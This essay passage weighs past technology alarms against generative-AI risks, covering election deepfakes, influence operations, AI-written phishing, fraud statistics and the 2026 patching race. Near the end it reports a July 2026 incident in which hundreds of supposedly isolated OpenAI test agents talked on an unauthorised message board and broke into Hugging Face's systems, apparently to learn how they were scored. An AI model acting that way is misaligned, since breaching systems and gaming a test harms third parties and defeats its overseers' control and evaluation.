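An experiment that measures the average effect on a few thousand people can easily miss serious harm to a few of them. If an algorithm made 1% of users 20 degrees colder towards the other party and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.2 degrees, a tenth of the margin of error in Piccardi and colleagues' study. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper on the YouTube experiments, acknowledges that there are practical limits to how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

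Extremism is rarer still. If researchers gave 4,000 people one-sided recommendations and none became an extremist, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 4,000, or 0.075%, by the rule of thumb for samples with no cases. Among YouTube's about 250 million users in the United States, that rate would mean nearly 190,000 new extremists.

Another problem is that the experiments were short. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania, whereas Cain watched far-right videos for more than three years. Small changes might add up over years, or they might wear off. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad while they were using X, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in their emotions.

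Experiments on individuals also leave everyone else's behaviour unchanged. If a platform rewards angry videos, creators may make more of them and politicians may copy the style, which would affect every group in an experiment equally. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer, and let far more creators earn money from advertising. Right-wing creators who already made long, provocative videos were well placed to benefit. No experiment on viewers could measure how these changes affected the supply of such videos.

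### People already drawn to extremism

The best-supported claim is that platforms help people who already have some interest in extremism. Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) describes a report by the research institute Data & Society that held creators mostly responsible, saying they were deliberately trying to radicalise viewers. Many appeared on one another's programmes, so a viewer who trusted one host could meet a more extreme guest without an algorithm's recommendation.

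Extremists hosted videos on YouTube and promoted them elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' study, about half of the visits to extremist channels came from outside YouTube, and 9% came directly from lightly moderated sites such as Gab and 4chan. The New York Times reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had studied far-right chat rooms and found that members cited YouTube as the cause of their conversion more often than anything else. People may misremember why they changed their minds, but these accounts are evidence about the small group who were converted, which experiments on average users miss.

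In 2016 a Facebook researcher found that the company's recommendation tools prompted 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups on the site, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2020. Many of those who joined may already have agreed with the group, but membership, unlike watching a video, put them in touch with people who shared their views.

Closing one platform may achieve little if its users can easily move. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research which found that after Parler, a right-wing social network, went offline in January 2021, its users replaced the conspiracy theories they had read there with similar material from other sites.

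A very small number of radicalised people can do great harm. In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He told the official inquiry that YouTube had been a far more important source of information and inspiration for him than extreme right-wing websites. He had reasons to mislead investigators, and nobody can know what he would have done without YouTube. Even so, surveys of average users would not have detected someone like him.

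### Hate crime

Economists have found better ways to test whether social media causes violence. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. In weeks when the far-right party AfD's Facebook page had more anti-refugee posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used that page. This link weakened during Facebook and local internet outages, which would not have happened if the same news events had merely provoked both the posts and the attacks.

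Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues studied hate crime and the use of VKontakte, Russia's main social network. The network's founder started it at his university in St Petersburg, and it spread earlier in cities that had sent more students there while he was studying. Its use therefore varied between cities for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Cities where more people used the network had more ethnic hate crimes, but only if nationalism had already been strong there. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, as one would expect if social media helped attackers to organise.

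A Russia-wide average would have hidden much of this, because the network had no detectable effect on hate crime in cities with little nationalism. Both studies estimate the effect of social media as a whole, so they don't show how much of it the algorithms caused.

### Myanmar

The most serious failure was in Myanmar. From August 2017 the army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Most internet users in the country then used little besides Facebook. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hatred and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. Some of the hateful material came from the army, which secretly ran pages that appeared to be about entertainment and beauty.

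Tufekci had worried that a company's algorithm might radicalise its users by accident. In Myanmar, the army used Facebook to prepare the public for violence that it then carried out itself. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had made this worse by promoting hateful posts. It is hard to say how much worse, because governments in Myanmar had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and the army did not need public support on Facebook to burn villages. The UN investigators called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence.

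Researchers and local activists had been warning Facebook about the problem since 2013. In 2014 a false rumour of rape that spread on Facebook set off riots in Mandalay, which killed two people. Yet in early 2015, when Facebook had millions of users in Myanmar, only two of the people reviewing posts for it could speak Burmese, according to a Reuters investigation. Facebook banned the head of the army in August 2018, a year after the mass killings began. That November it admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

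## What decided how well society adapted?

Society adapted best when the organisations able to reduce a harm lost money from it, noticed it quickly and could protect many people at once. Email providers and card companies met all three conditions. YouTube and Facebook could also protect many people, but they earned money from the viewing that critics wanted them to discourage. Y2K fits the pattern less well, because many managers acted only after outsiders pressed them to.

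### The five alarms compared

The table divides the gap between each forecast and its outcome into overestimated hazard, ordinary adaptation and warning-driven prevention. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Alarm | Forecast | What happened | Overestimated hazard | Ordinary adaptation | Warning-driven prevention | Confidence in the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Some serious disruption or, in the gloomiest forecasts, a global recession | Hundreds of mostly minor faults | Large for embedded chips, small for big systems | Moderate | Large for big systems, small for small firms | Moderate for chips, low overall |
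| Spam | People lose confidence in email and abandon it | Email survived, at a high cost | Small | Large | Small | Fairly high |
| Photo manipulation | Photographs lose their value as evidence | Courts and newspapers still use them, but sexual fakes spread | Large | Moderate | Small | Moderate for courts, low for social media |
| Identity theft | A fast-growing crime with heavy losses | Far more victims than officials estimated, most of whom lost little or nothing | Large for the typical loss, none for the number of victims | Large | Small | Moderate |
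| Online radicalisation | YouTube draws ordinary users to extremes | Few ordinary users seem affected, but social media contributed to violence against minorities | Probably large for ordinary users, none for minorities | Small | Unknown | Low |

The evidence is clearest for spam, because providers counted what they blocked and the Pew Research Center repeated its questions for almost four years. It is weakest for radicalisation, because most of the good measurements began after YouTube had changed its recommendations. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) questions the common view that small or null experimental results show that people worry too much about social media.

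Five cases are too few to decide between six explanations of why some adaptations worked better than others. Comparisons within a case are more useful, because fewer other things differ.

### Who paid and who could act

When an American customer disputed a card payment, the bank had to refund it or show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with saying their cash machines were secure, so anyone who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet Anderson and Moore report in *The Economics of Information Security* that British banks spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. They think bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

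The same explanation applies to ordinary computer users. The economist Hal Varian observed in 2000 that someone might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack a company's website. People whose hijacked computers sent spam had equally little reason to pay for protection.

Y2K fits this explanation worst. Companies would have paid for their own failures, yet many were slow to start because the technicians who understood the problem didn't control the money. Many then overspent because managers feared being blamed for a failure.

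How many people have to act also matters. Anderson and Moore explain that security can depend on the least careful person, on everyone's combined effort or on the best effort anyone makes. Suppose 100 organisations each have an independent 99% chance of succeeding. If all of them must succeed, the overall chance is only about 37%. If one success protects everyone, the overall chance is above 99% even when each organisation has only a 5% chance.

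With spam filters, and with Y2K tests of widely used equipment, one good effort could protect a great many people.

Photographs fit this explanation worst, because thousands of courts and newspapers, not a large company, kept them usable as evidence. They worked separately, with methods older than the computer. A company that can protect millions of people may also not do it, as Facebook's slow response in Myanmar showed.

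### What people could see and undo

People notice spam the same day and can see a fraudulent charge on their next statement, but a gradual change in someone's politics can take years to notice and longer to explain. The psychologist Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology's effects at Cornell University, argue that this delay benefits technology companies. According to the University of Cambridge, they say that independent researchers lack the money and data to produce good evidence in time, and that companies then use the lack of evidence to resist regulation.

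Orben and Matias propose public registries where people could report harm from technology, as they already report polluted rivers. A registry could reveal a new kind of harm sooner. It would be less useful for measuring how fast the harm is growing, because publicity encourages people to report, as it probably did with identity theft.

The visibility explanation also fits Y2K worst, because most of the failures had not happened yet. But engineers could cause them early by setting clocks forward. Researchers have no similar way to test what ten years of recommendations will do to a viewer. Even obvious harm may continue if the people who see it can't stop it, as victims of sexual deepfakes found.

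Some failures are also much easier to reverse than others. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) discusses David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time a technology's harms are clear, so much else depends on it that changing it is "difficult, expensive and slow". Collingridge therefore favoured technologies that tolerate errors and are easy to correct. Email providers could improve their filters by trial and error, because a user could often find a lost message in the junk folder. No change Facebook made after August 2017 could undo the killings the army had already carried out in Myanmar.

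Identity theft fits this explanation worst. Misuse of an existing card is the easiest form to reverse, yet it accounts for most of the long-term growth in victims. Refunds limit the harm to each cardholder, but they also make the crime easier to tolerate.

### Opponents and deadlines

Spam is one of the clearest successes, even though it had some of the most persistent opponents and problems with an adaptable opponent should be harder to control. Spammers could rewrite a message that a filter blocked, whereas the Y2K date fault was gone for good once an engineer changed a program to use four-digit years. But spammers had to send millions of messages to make money, and large providers could spot mail on that scale. The providers also had a reason to stop it, because they needed email to keep working. Criminals who pose as a supplier and need only one reply have been much harder to stop.

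The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that well-known security measures could have prevented most of the damaging cyberattacks up to that time. He thought organisations had neglected these measures because they mostly faced ordinary crime and mistakes, not a "Cyber Pearl Harbor".

A fixed deadline helped with Y2K because auditors and customers could demand proof by the same date. Spam is again the worst fit, since filters improved quickly without a deadline, while the two-year target that Bill Gates announced passed without a solution. Organisations can also set their own deadlines, as the card networks did when they made shops without chip readers pay for some frauds. Gates's target carried no such penalty, and a deadline probably matters mainly because of the consequences of missing it.

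### Recurring errors in the forecasts

Harm did not always grow with the number of incidents, though forecasters often extended the trend in incidents and assumed that it would. Identity theft affected a growing share of American adults between 2012 and 2018, while losses per adult fell. The volume of spam was an even worse guide to its harm.

Another common error was to assume that only users could defend against these threats. Most people are poor at spotting altered photographs, and email users did little to protect themselves from spam. Forecasters who noticed these weaknesses were right about individuals but overlooked the editors, email providers and banks that could protect them. Their pessimism was more accurate where people faced the problem alone, as with a fake picture in a social media feed.

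Forecasters also tended to expect one failure to set off others. In a 2019 essay (abstract reproduced in Schneier's *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*), Odlyzko wrote that the world had not suffered any of the often-predicted giant digital catastrophes. He credited improvised defences, mostly adapted from those already protecting the physical world.

People may expect a chain reaction partly because they confuse it with many failures that share a cause. Anderson and Moore note that insurers dislike risks such as Y2K because one fault can affect many customers at once. If the same fault makes 1,000 offices print the wrong date one morning, each office can still fix its own printer. In a chain reaction, one office's failure would stop the next from working. Most Y2K faults seem to have stayed local because staff could reset a date or work on paper.

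Many warnings were wrong about who would be harmed or through which channel. Early writers on faked photographs overlooked the women who became the main victims of sexual fakes. American commentators on online radicalisation worried more about YouTube viewers at home than about minorities abroad. Officials concerned about identity theft spoke mostly of consumers, but some of the largest losses fell on government benefit programmes. This kind of error can misdirect protection even if the estimate of total harm is about right.

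### When a problem only looks solved

People can also call a problem solved when someone else is paying for it. Suppose a new security system cuts card fraud losses in shops from 100 units to 40, but costs 25 units to run and moves 20 units of fraud online. The shops would report a 60% improvement, although the total cost to society would fall by only 15%, to 85 units.

British banks could have underestimated fraud losses by counting only refunds, because customers bore the cost of the claims the banks rejected. Email users rarely think about the people and equipment that keep their inboxes usable. A growing economy can absorb billions of dollars in fraud and security costs, so its growth doesn't show that the problem is small. Odlyzko, however, took society's continuing progress as a sign that cybersecurity was not very important.

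Measures against one harm can create another. Britain planned to check the ages of people who visited pornographic websites, and Orben expected this to require databases of very sensitive personal information. A forecaster who counted only the children kept off those sites would miss the new danger of a data breach.

### Why alarms recur

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. The United States had 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Orben uses Preston's study to introduce her "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", named after the Greek king condemned to push a boulder uphill forever.

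The cycle begins when people worry about a new technology. Politicians gain attention by promising to act but leave it to scientists to find the answers. The scientists start with broad questions already asked about older technologies, such as whether radio makes children anxious. Before they have useful answers, another technology arrives and public attention moves on.

Orben thinks these worries spread easily because many people believe that technology changes society and that society has no influence over it. In one study, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology was an autonomous force that nobody could stop. A forecaster who shares this belief will tend to leave society's adaptation out of the forecast.

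Orben's account fits radicalisation best, since researchers were still arguing about YouTube when attention turned to AI. It fits Y2K and spam less well, because engineers fixed much of what people had complained about. Orben doesn't claim that a forgotten worry was baseless. She wants researchers to produce evidence faster so that governments can act before a harmful technology becomes hard to change.

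Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who opposes most internet regulation, emphasises motives more. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, describes a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, especially one that young people use. A technopanic depends on "threat inflation", in which influential people make a danger seem greater or more urgent than a neutral analysis would.

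Bad news attracts readers, and fear helps campaign groups raise money and companies sell protection. Thierer also cites research showing that people expect the media to influence others more than themselves. For example, a viewer who feels safe watching extremist videos may still want to keep them from everyone else. He argues that education, better tools and experience usually deal with such risks better than bans do.

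One of Thierer's examples is Gmail, which some privacy advocates tried to stop in 2004 because Google planned to scan messages to choose advertisements. By mid-2012 about 425 million people used it. Its popularity shows that people accepted the service, but is poor evidence that it did no harm to privacy. Thierer suggests several reasons why panics pass, including that new fears arise, journalists get bored and people get used to change, and leaves the question to future research. His examples therefore can't show how much of the original danger was imaginary.

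A person's motive for giving a warning is a weak test of whether the warning is right. Martyn Thomas sold Y2K services, but his colleagues in the industry still found real faults. Companies that profit from a technology also have a motive to play down its dangers.

The word "panic" is also a problem because it implies that people are overreacting. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, points out that outsiders almost always apply the label and the people concerned would usually reject it. If researchers call something a panic only when they think the fear is excessive, their finding that panics are excessive is circular. People can also apply the label before anyone knows the outcome, as Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) did to fears about AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*.

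In *Beyond 'Media Panics'*, Buckingham and Jensen (2012) make a related criticism of research on children and the media. They question the researchers' claim to be rational and their tendency to view history from today's standpoint. A worry that seems silly today may have been reasonable when nobody knew how the technology would develop.

Garland wants to keep the idea of a moral panic. He thinks researchers can often measure how common or harmful something is, and he cites the British scare over satanic child abuse in the early 1990s as a fear that seems to have had no basis. But he also describes how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about moral panics, set out to debunk fears of child pornography on the web. Jenkins found a great deal of it, and in 2001 he published a book to raise concern instead.

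One of Thierer's examples of threat inflation concerns the same crime. An American charity for missing and exploited children had repeatedly said that the online trade in child pornography was worth $20 billion a year, but could not produce evidence for the figure. Jenkins had already shown that the problem itself was real.

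## Have alarms about generative AI followed the same course?

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request, has set off several alarms since 2019, with differing outcomes. Warnings about machine-written falsehoods in 2019 and deepfakes in the 2024 elections mostly overestimated the immediate harm. Criminals do use AI for fraud, but the FBI could link it to only about 4% of the losses reported to it in 2025. Warnings that AI would find dangerous software flaws and break into computers have so far been more accurate, though it's too early to say how much harm will follow.

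### The model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 the research company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. At first the company released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, according to its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

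OpenAI then released bigger versions in stages, watching for misuse and giving other people time to adapt. The smallest version, released first, had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

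Holding the model back probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse. Several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and one announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. From November anyone could download the full model, but no surge in propaganda seems to have followed. The alarm therefore overestimated what GPT-2 itself could do.

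Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had released its own language model, Grover, in stages too.

OpenAI's longer-term forecast has held up better. The company expected more misuse as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent, and its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) predicted that the problems of large models would grow. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malicious software. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that scammers were using ChatGPT to sound more engaging and more like native speakers. The company's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas for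 social media and asked for code to automate their logins.

These uses closely match the ones OpenAI listed in 2019. Its warning was wrong about GPT-2 but right about its successors, so it would have been premature to dismiss the warning after a year.

It is still unclear whether the delay helped anyone prepare. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that the company was creating one. OpenAI also used the time to study detection. It found that text from larger models was harder to identify as machine-written and expected the problem to get worse.

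### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Before the elections of 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people voted, as Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reported.

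The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive voters. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, for example by editing a picture or hiring an actor.

The best-known deception was a telephone call to up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024, in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and a jury later acquitted him of the charges. PolitiFact thought the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

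The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. But a small effect would be almost impossible to detect. If a fake changed one vote in 500 in an election with a million voters, it would change 2,000 votes. That is enough to decide a close race, but too few to detect in a poll with a margin of error of three points. The evidence against an "atomic bomb" is therefore much stronger than the evidence against a few altered local results.

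Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, reached a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*. Voters already see far more political material than they can take in, so an extra false video has to compete for their attention. Most people's votes also depend on loyalties that one video rarely changes. In a shorter article, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, they argued that people should worry more about humans than about AI systems. They also warned that the alarm itself could lower trust in democracy and draw attention away from other abuses, such as sexual deepfakes.

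*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation, based on how creators of political content use AI. Influencers and consultants mostly used AI openly or to promote their own side, because a hidden fake could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. There were exceptions, including some frauds that had a real impact. If fear of these consequences holds most creators back, cheaper and better tools will not necessarily lead to many more deceptive fakes. But this restraint doesn't apply to foreign governments or anonymous accounts.

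The warnings led to some preventive measures. Technology platforms made commitments on election safety in 2024, and many American states passed laws on political deepfakes. Most of those laws only require campaigns to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the magazine that legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems" because the technology was changing so fast.

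Deepfakes were common in American campaigns by the spring of 2026, but counting them doesn't show whether they changed any votes. Researchers also know little about local races, where a fake might do more damage because there are fewer reporters to check it. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an attempt to fill this gap by collecting AI-made material directly from American political consultants, who are unlikely to volunteer their most dishonest work.

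The American midterm elections of November 2026 are too recent to judge, but they may have involved a risk that got less attention in 2024. Hendrix (2026) pointed out in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now ask chatbots for information about elections. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date could mislead a voter even if nobody meant to deceive.

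### Russian and Iranian operations

Foreign governments are more patient than most campaigns and have less to fear from the courts. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that the Russians ran in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently didn't know who was behind it, did most of its research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

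One Russian scheme went further. The operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that at least one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had come across, but its success depended on fooling a school, which people could do long before AI.

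The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI not only saved the Iranians time but also made their writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier.

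Other cases also suggest that reach matters more than the amount of text. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes a fake institute whose articles were partly copied from real scholars. ChatGPT wrote the posts promoting the institute's website but did not write the articles. Another report in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* series, from 2026, covers an operation linked to China. OpenAI gave the operation the lowest rating on a scale of how far propaganda spreads, because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider public.

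OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", though AI made some of the work easier. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it sees only the people who use its own products. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. Linvill thinks relying on ChatGPT for these reports helped get them caught.

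An AI company that can read its customers' requests has an advantage similar to that of an email provider that sees the same spammer in millions of inboxes. But it loses that advantage when operators move to another company's model or run one on their own computers. OpenAI already noticed in 2025 that more and more of the groups it banned were using several models.

### Phishing that an AI wrote

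*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested AI-written phishing emails on volunteers. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by the AI model GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that followed a set of rules human experts had developed.

A year later, the gap between AI and human experts had closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, mostly recruited through universities, into four groups. Among those sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those sent one written by human experts. An AI tool that looked up each person online and then wrote a personal message also achieved 54%, rising to 56% when humans helped it.

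With only about 25 people in each group, the true figure for the AI emails could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more willing than usual to click. Clicking on a link is also only the first step towards losing money.

The change in cost may matter more. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person and found accurate, useful information in 88% of cases. Suppose one personal email in 200 earns a criminal $1,000, an average of $5 per email. If a human paid $20 an hour takes half an hour to research and write each one, the criminal loses an average of $5 per email. If an AI does the same work for ten cents, the criminal makes $4.90. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the criminal has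 many targets.

Defenders can use the same technology. When Heiding and colleagues tested AI models as detectors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 genuine ones. But by the rule of thumb for samples with no errors, 18 emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in six, which would make a filter unusable. Existing filters also still had some effect, since the researchers had to rewrite their ordinary phishing email several times before email programs stopped blocking it.

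People are not much better at recognising cloned voices. In an experiment published in 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners thought a real voice and its clone belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time.

### How much fraud is due to AI?

Official loss figures are less dramatic than the experiments. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025, which recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses.

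| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other false relationships | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and related impersonation | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
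| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The scam most often mentioned in warnings about cloned voices, a call that seems to come from a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million.

The FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, so its figures are probably too low. A well-written email looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it. The count could also be too high if it includes victims who only suspected AI or who put money into a fake AI company. In business email compromise, the average AI-related loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such cases. The difference may arise because AI makes these frauds more lucrative, or because victims are more likely to notice AI in the most elaborate ones.

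The timing also suggests that AI did not start the rise in fraud. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Growth then slowed to about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Even if all of the $893 million had been new in 2025, it would account for only about a fifth of that year's $4.3 billion increase.

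Other causes are easier to see. More than half of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Gangs based in Southeast Asia run many of the largest investment scams and force trafficking victims to do the work. An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review that far more people were reporting losses of $100,000 or more. The FTC reports that losses to impostors of every kind nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, to $3.5 billion, but it doesn't separate out impostors who used AI.

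*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), from the campaign group Consumer Federation of America, tries to correct for unreported crime and puts losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, but the group's total for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so the higher estimate doesn't show that AI accounts for a larger share.

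Authorities have responded mainly to fraud in general. The FBI says an operation against cryptocurrency scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. A 2024 FTC rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies has led to a dozen cases and more than $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. Only one year of AI figures is available, so nobody can yet say how fast AI's share of fraud is growing.

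### The 2026 race to patch software

AI has also become good at finding software flaws that let intruders in. In autumn 2026 it helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and then a flaw in Java, which many large companies depend on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix, and on 17 November the US government urged organisations to install it (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press).

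Publishing a patch endangers people who don't install it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and work out how to break into computers that still run the old one. Google reported in November that criminals were using AI to do this. AI can shorten the time people have to install a patch before attackers are able to exploit the flaw.

Hurried repairs can also cause damage. On 17 November the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost an internal network it uses for classified information. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP warning had caused some systems to "not come back up". Grantham-Philips and colleagues also mention limited outages and delays elsewhere caused by the PHP repairs.

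Other incidents have not been shown to involve AI. In the week that Microsoft's email service failed, a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple had problems too. The companies and the government said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. Someone did break into an unclassified CIA system, but it is not clear who.

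The public reacted to the cluster of outages as a whole. Mathis (2026) reported a wave of panic buying in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, much like the stockpiling economists expected before 2000. Goldstein (2026) wrote in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the frightening part was that the outages were not attacks.

The new problem is harder than Y2K, when organisations everywhere also had to repair old software before it failed.

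| | Y2K | The patching race of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One date, known decades ahead | A new deadline for each flaw, often very soon |
| Adversary | None | Criminals and spies, who can learn from each repair |
| Who writes the repair | Software suppliers and organisations' own programmers | Mainly the maintainers of widely shared software |
| Who has to install it | Each organisation, usually after months of testing | Each organisation, often with little time to test |
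| When the work ends | Once every important date works | Not while AI keeps finding new flaws |

One good patch can protect millions of computers, and email providers had the same advantage of scale against spam. But each organisation still has to install the patch, and an intruder needs to find only one that hasn't. Patches can also break systems. Engineers had years to test their Y2K repairs, but some still caused failures, including the loss of the Pentagon's satellite intelligence.

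AI helps attackers work faster, which leaves companies less time to test security patches before installing them. Suppose that installing a patch immediately carries a 2% chance of an outage costing $1 million, and that a week of testing would cut the chance to 0.5%. Testing then saves $15,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, waiting makes sense only if the chance of one during that week is below 0.3%. As AI raises that chance, a sensible manager will test less and accept more outages.

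AI could eventually return the advantage to defenders by writing and testing repairs as quickly as it finds flaws. Justin Cappos, a computer security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not yet quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Others expect more trouble first, as in the Oman Observer headline *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026).

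The race began only weeks ago, so no one can yet know how many attacks the patches prevented or how many flaws attackers will use. If the patches work, most people may remember only the outages, and the hurry will look like a mistake.

### The break-in of July 2026

Researchers have warned for years that an AI system might pursue a goal in ways its developers never intended and would not allow. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) on computer security problems. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

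METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days. Most seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

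This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had when it held back GPT-2, because the warning was about something AI has now done outside a laboratory. But the agents were already working on hacking tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that do office work or answer customers.

The agents also broke into one company's systems when another company was best able to prevent it. That arrangement worked badly for British bank customers and for people whose hijacked computers sent spam. OpenAI does have a reason to improve its safeguards, because it has a reputation to protect. After five months, it is too early to tell whether any improvements will keep pace with more capable agents.

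## Are past false alarms evidence against catastrophic AI risk?

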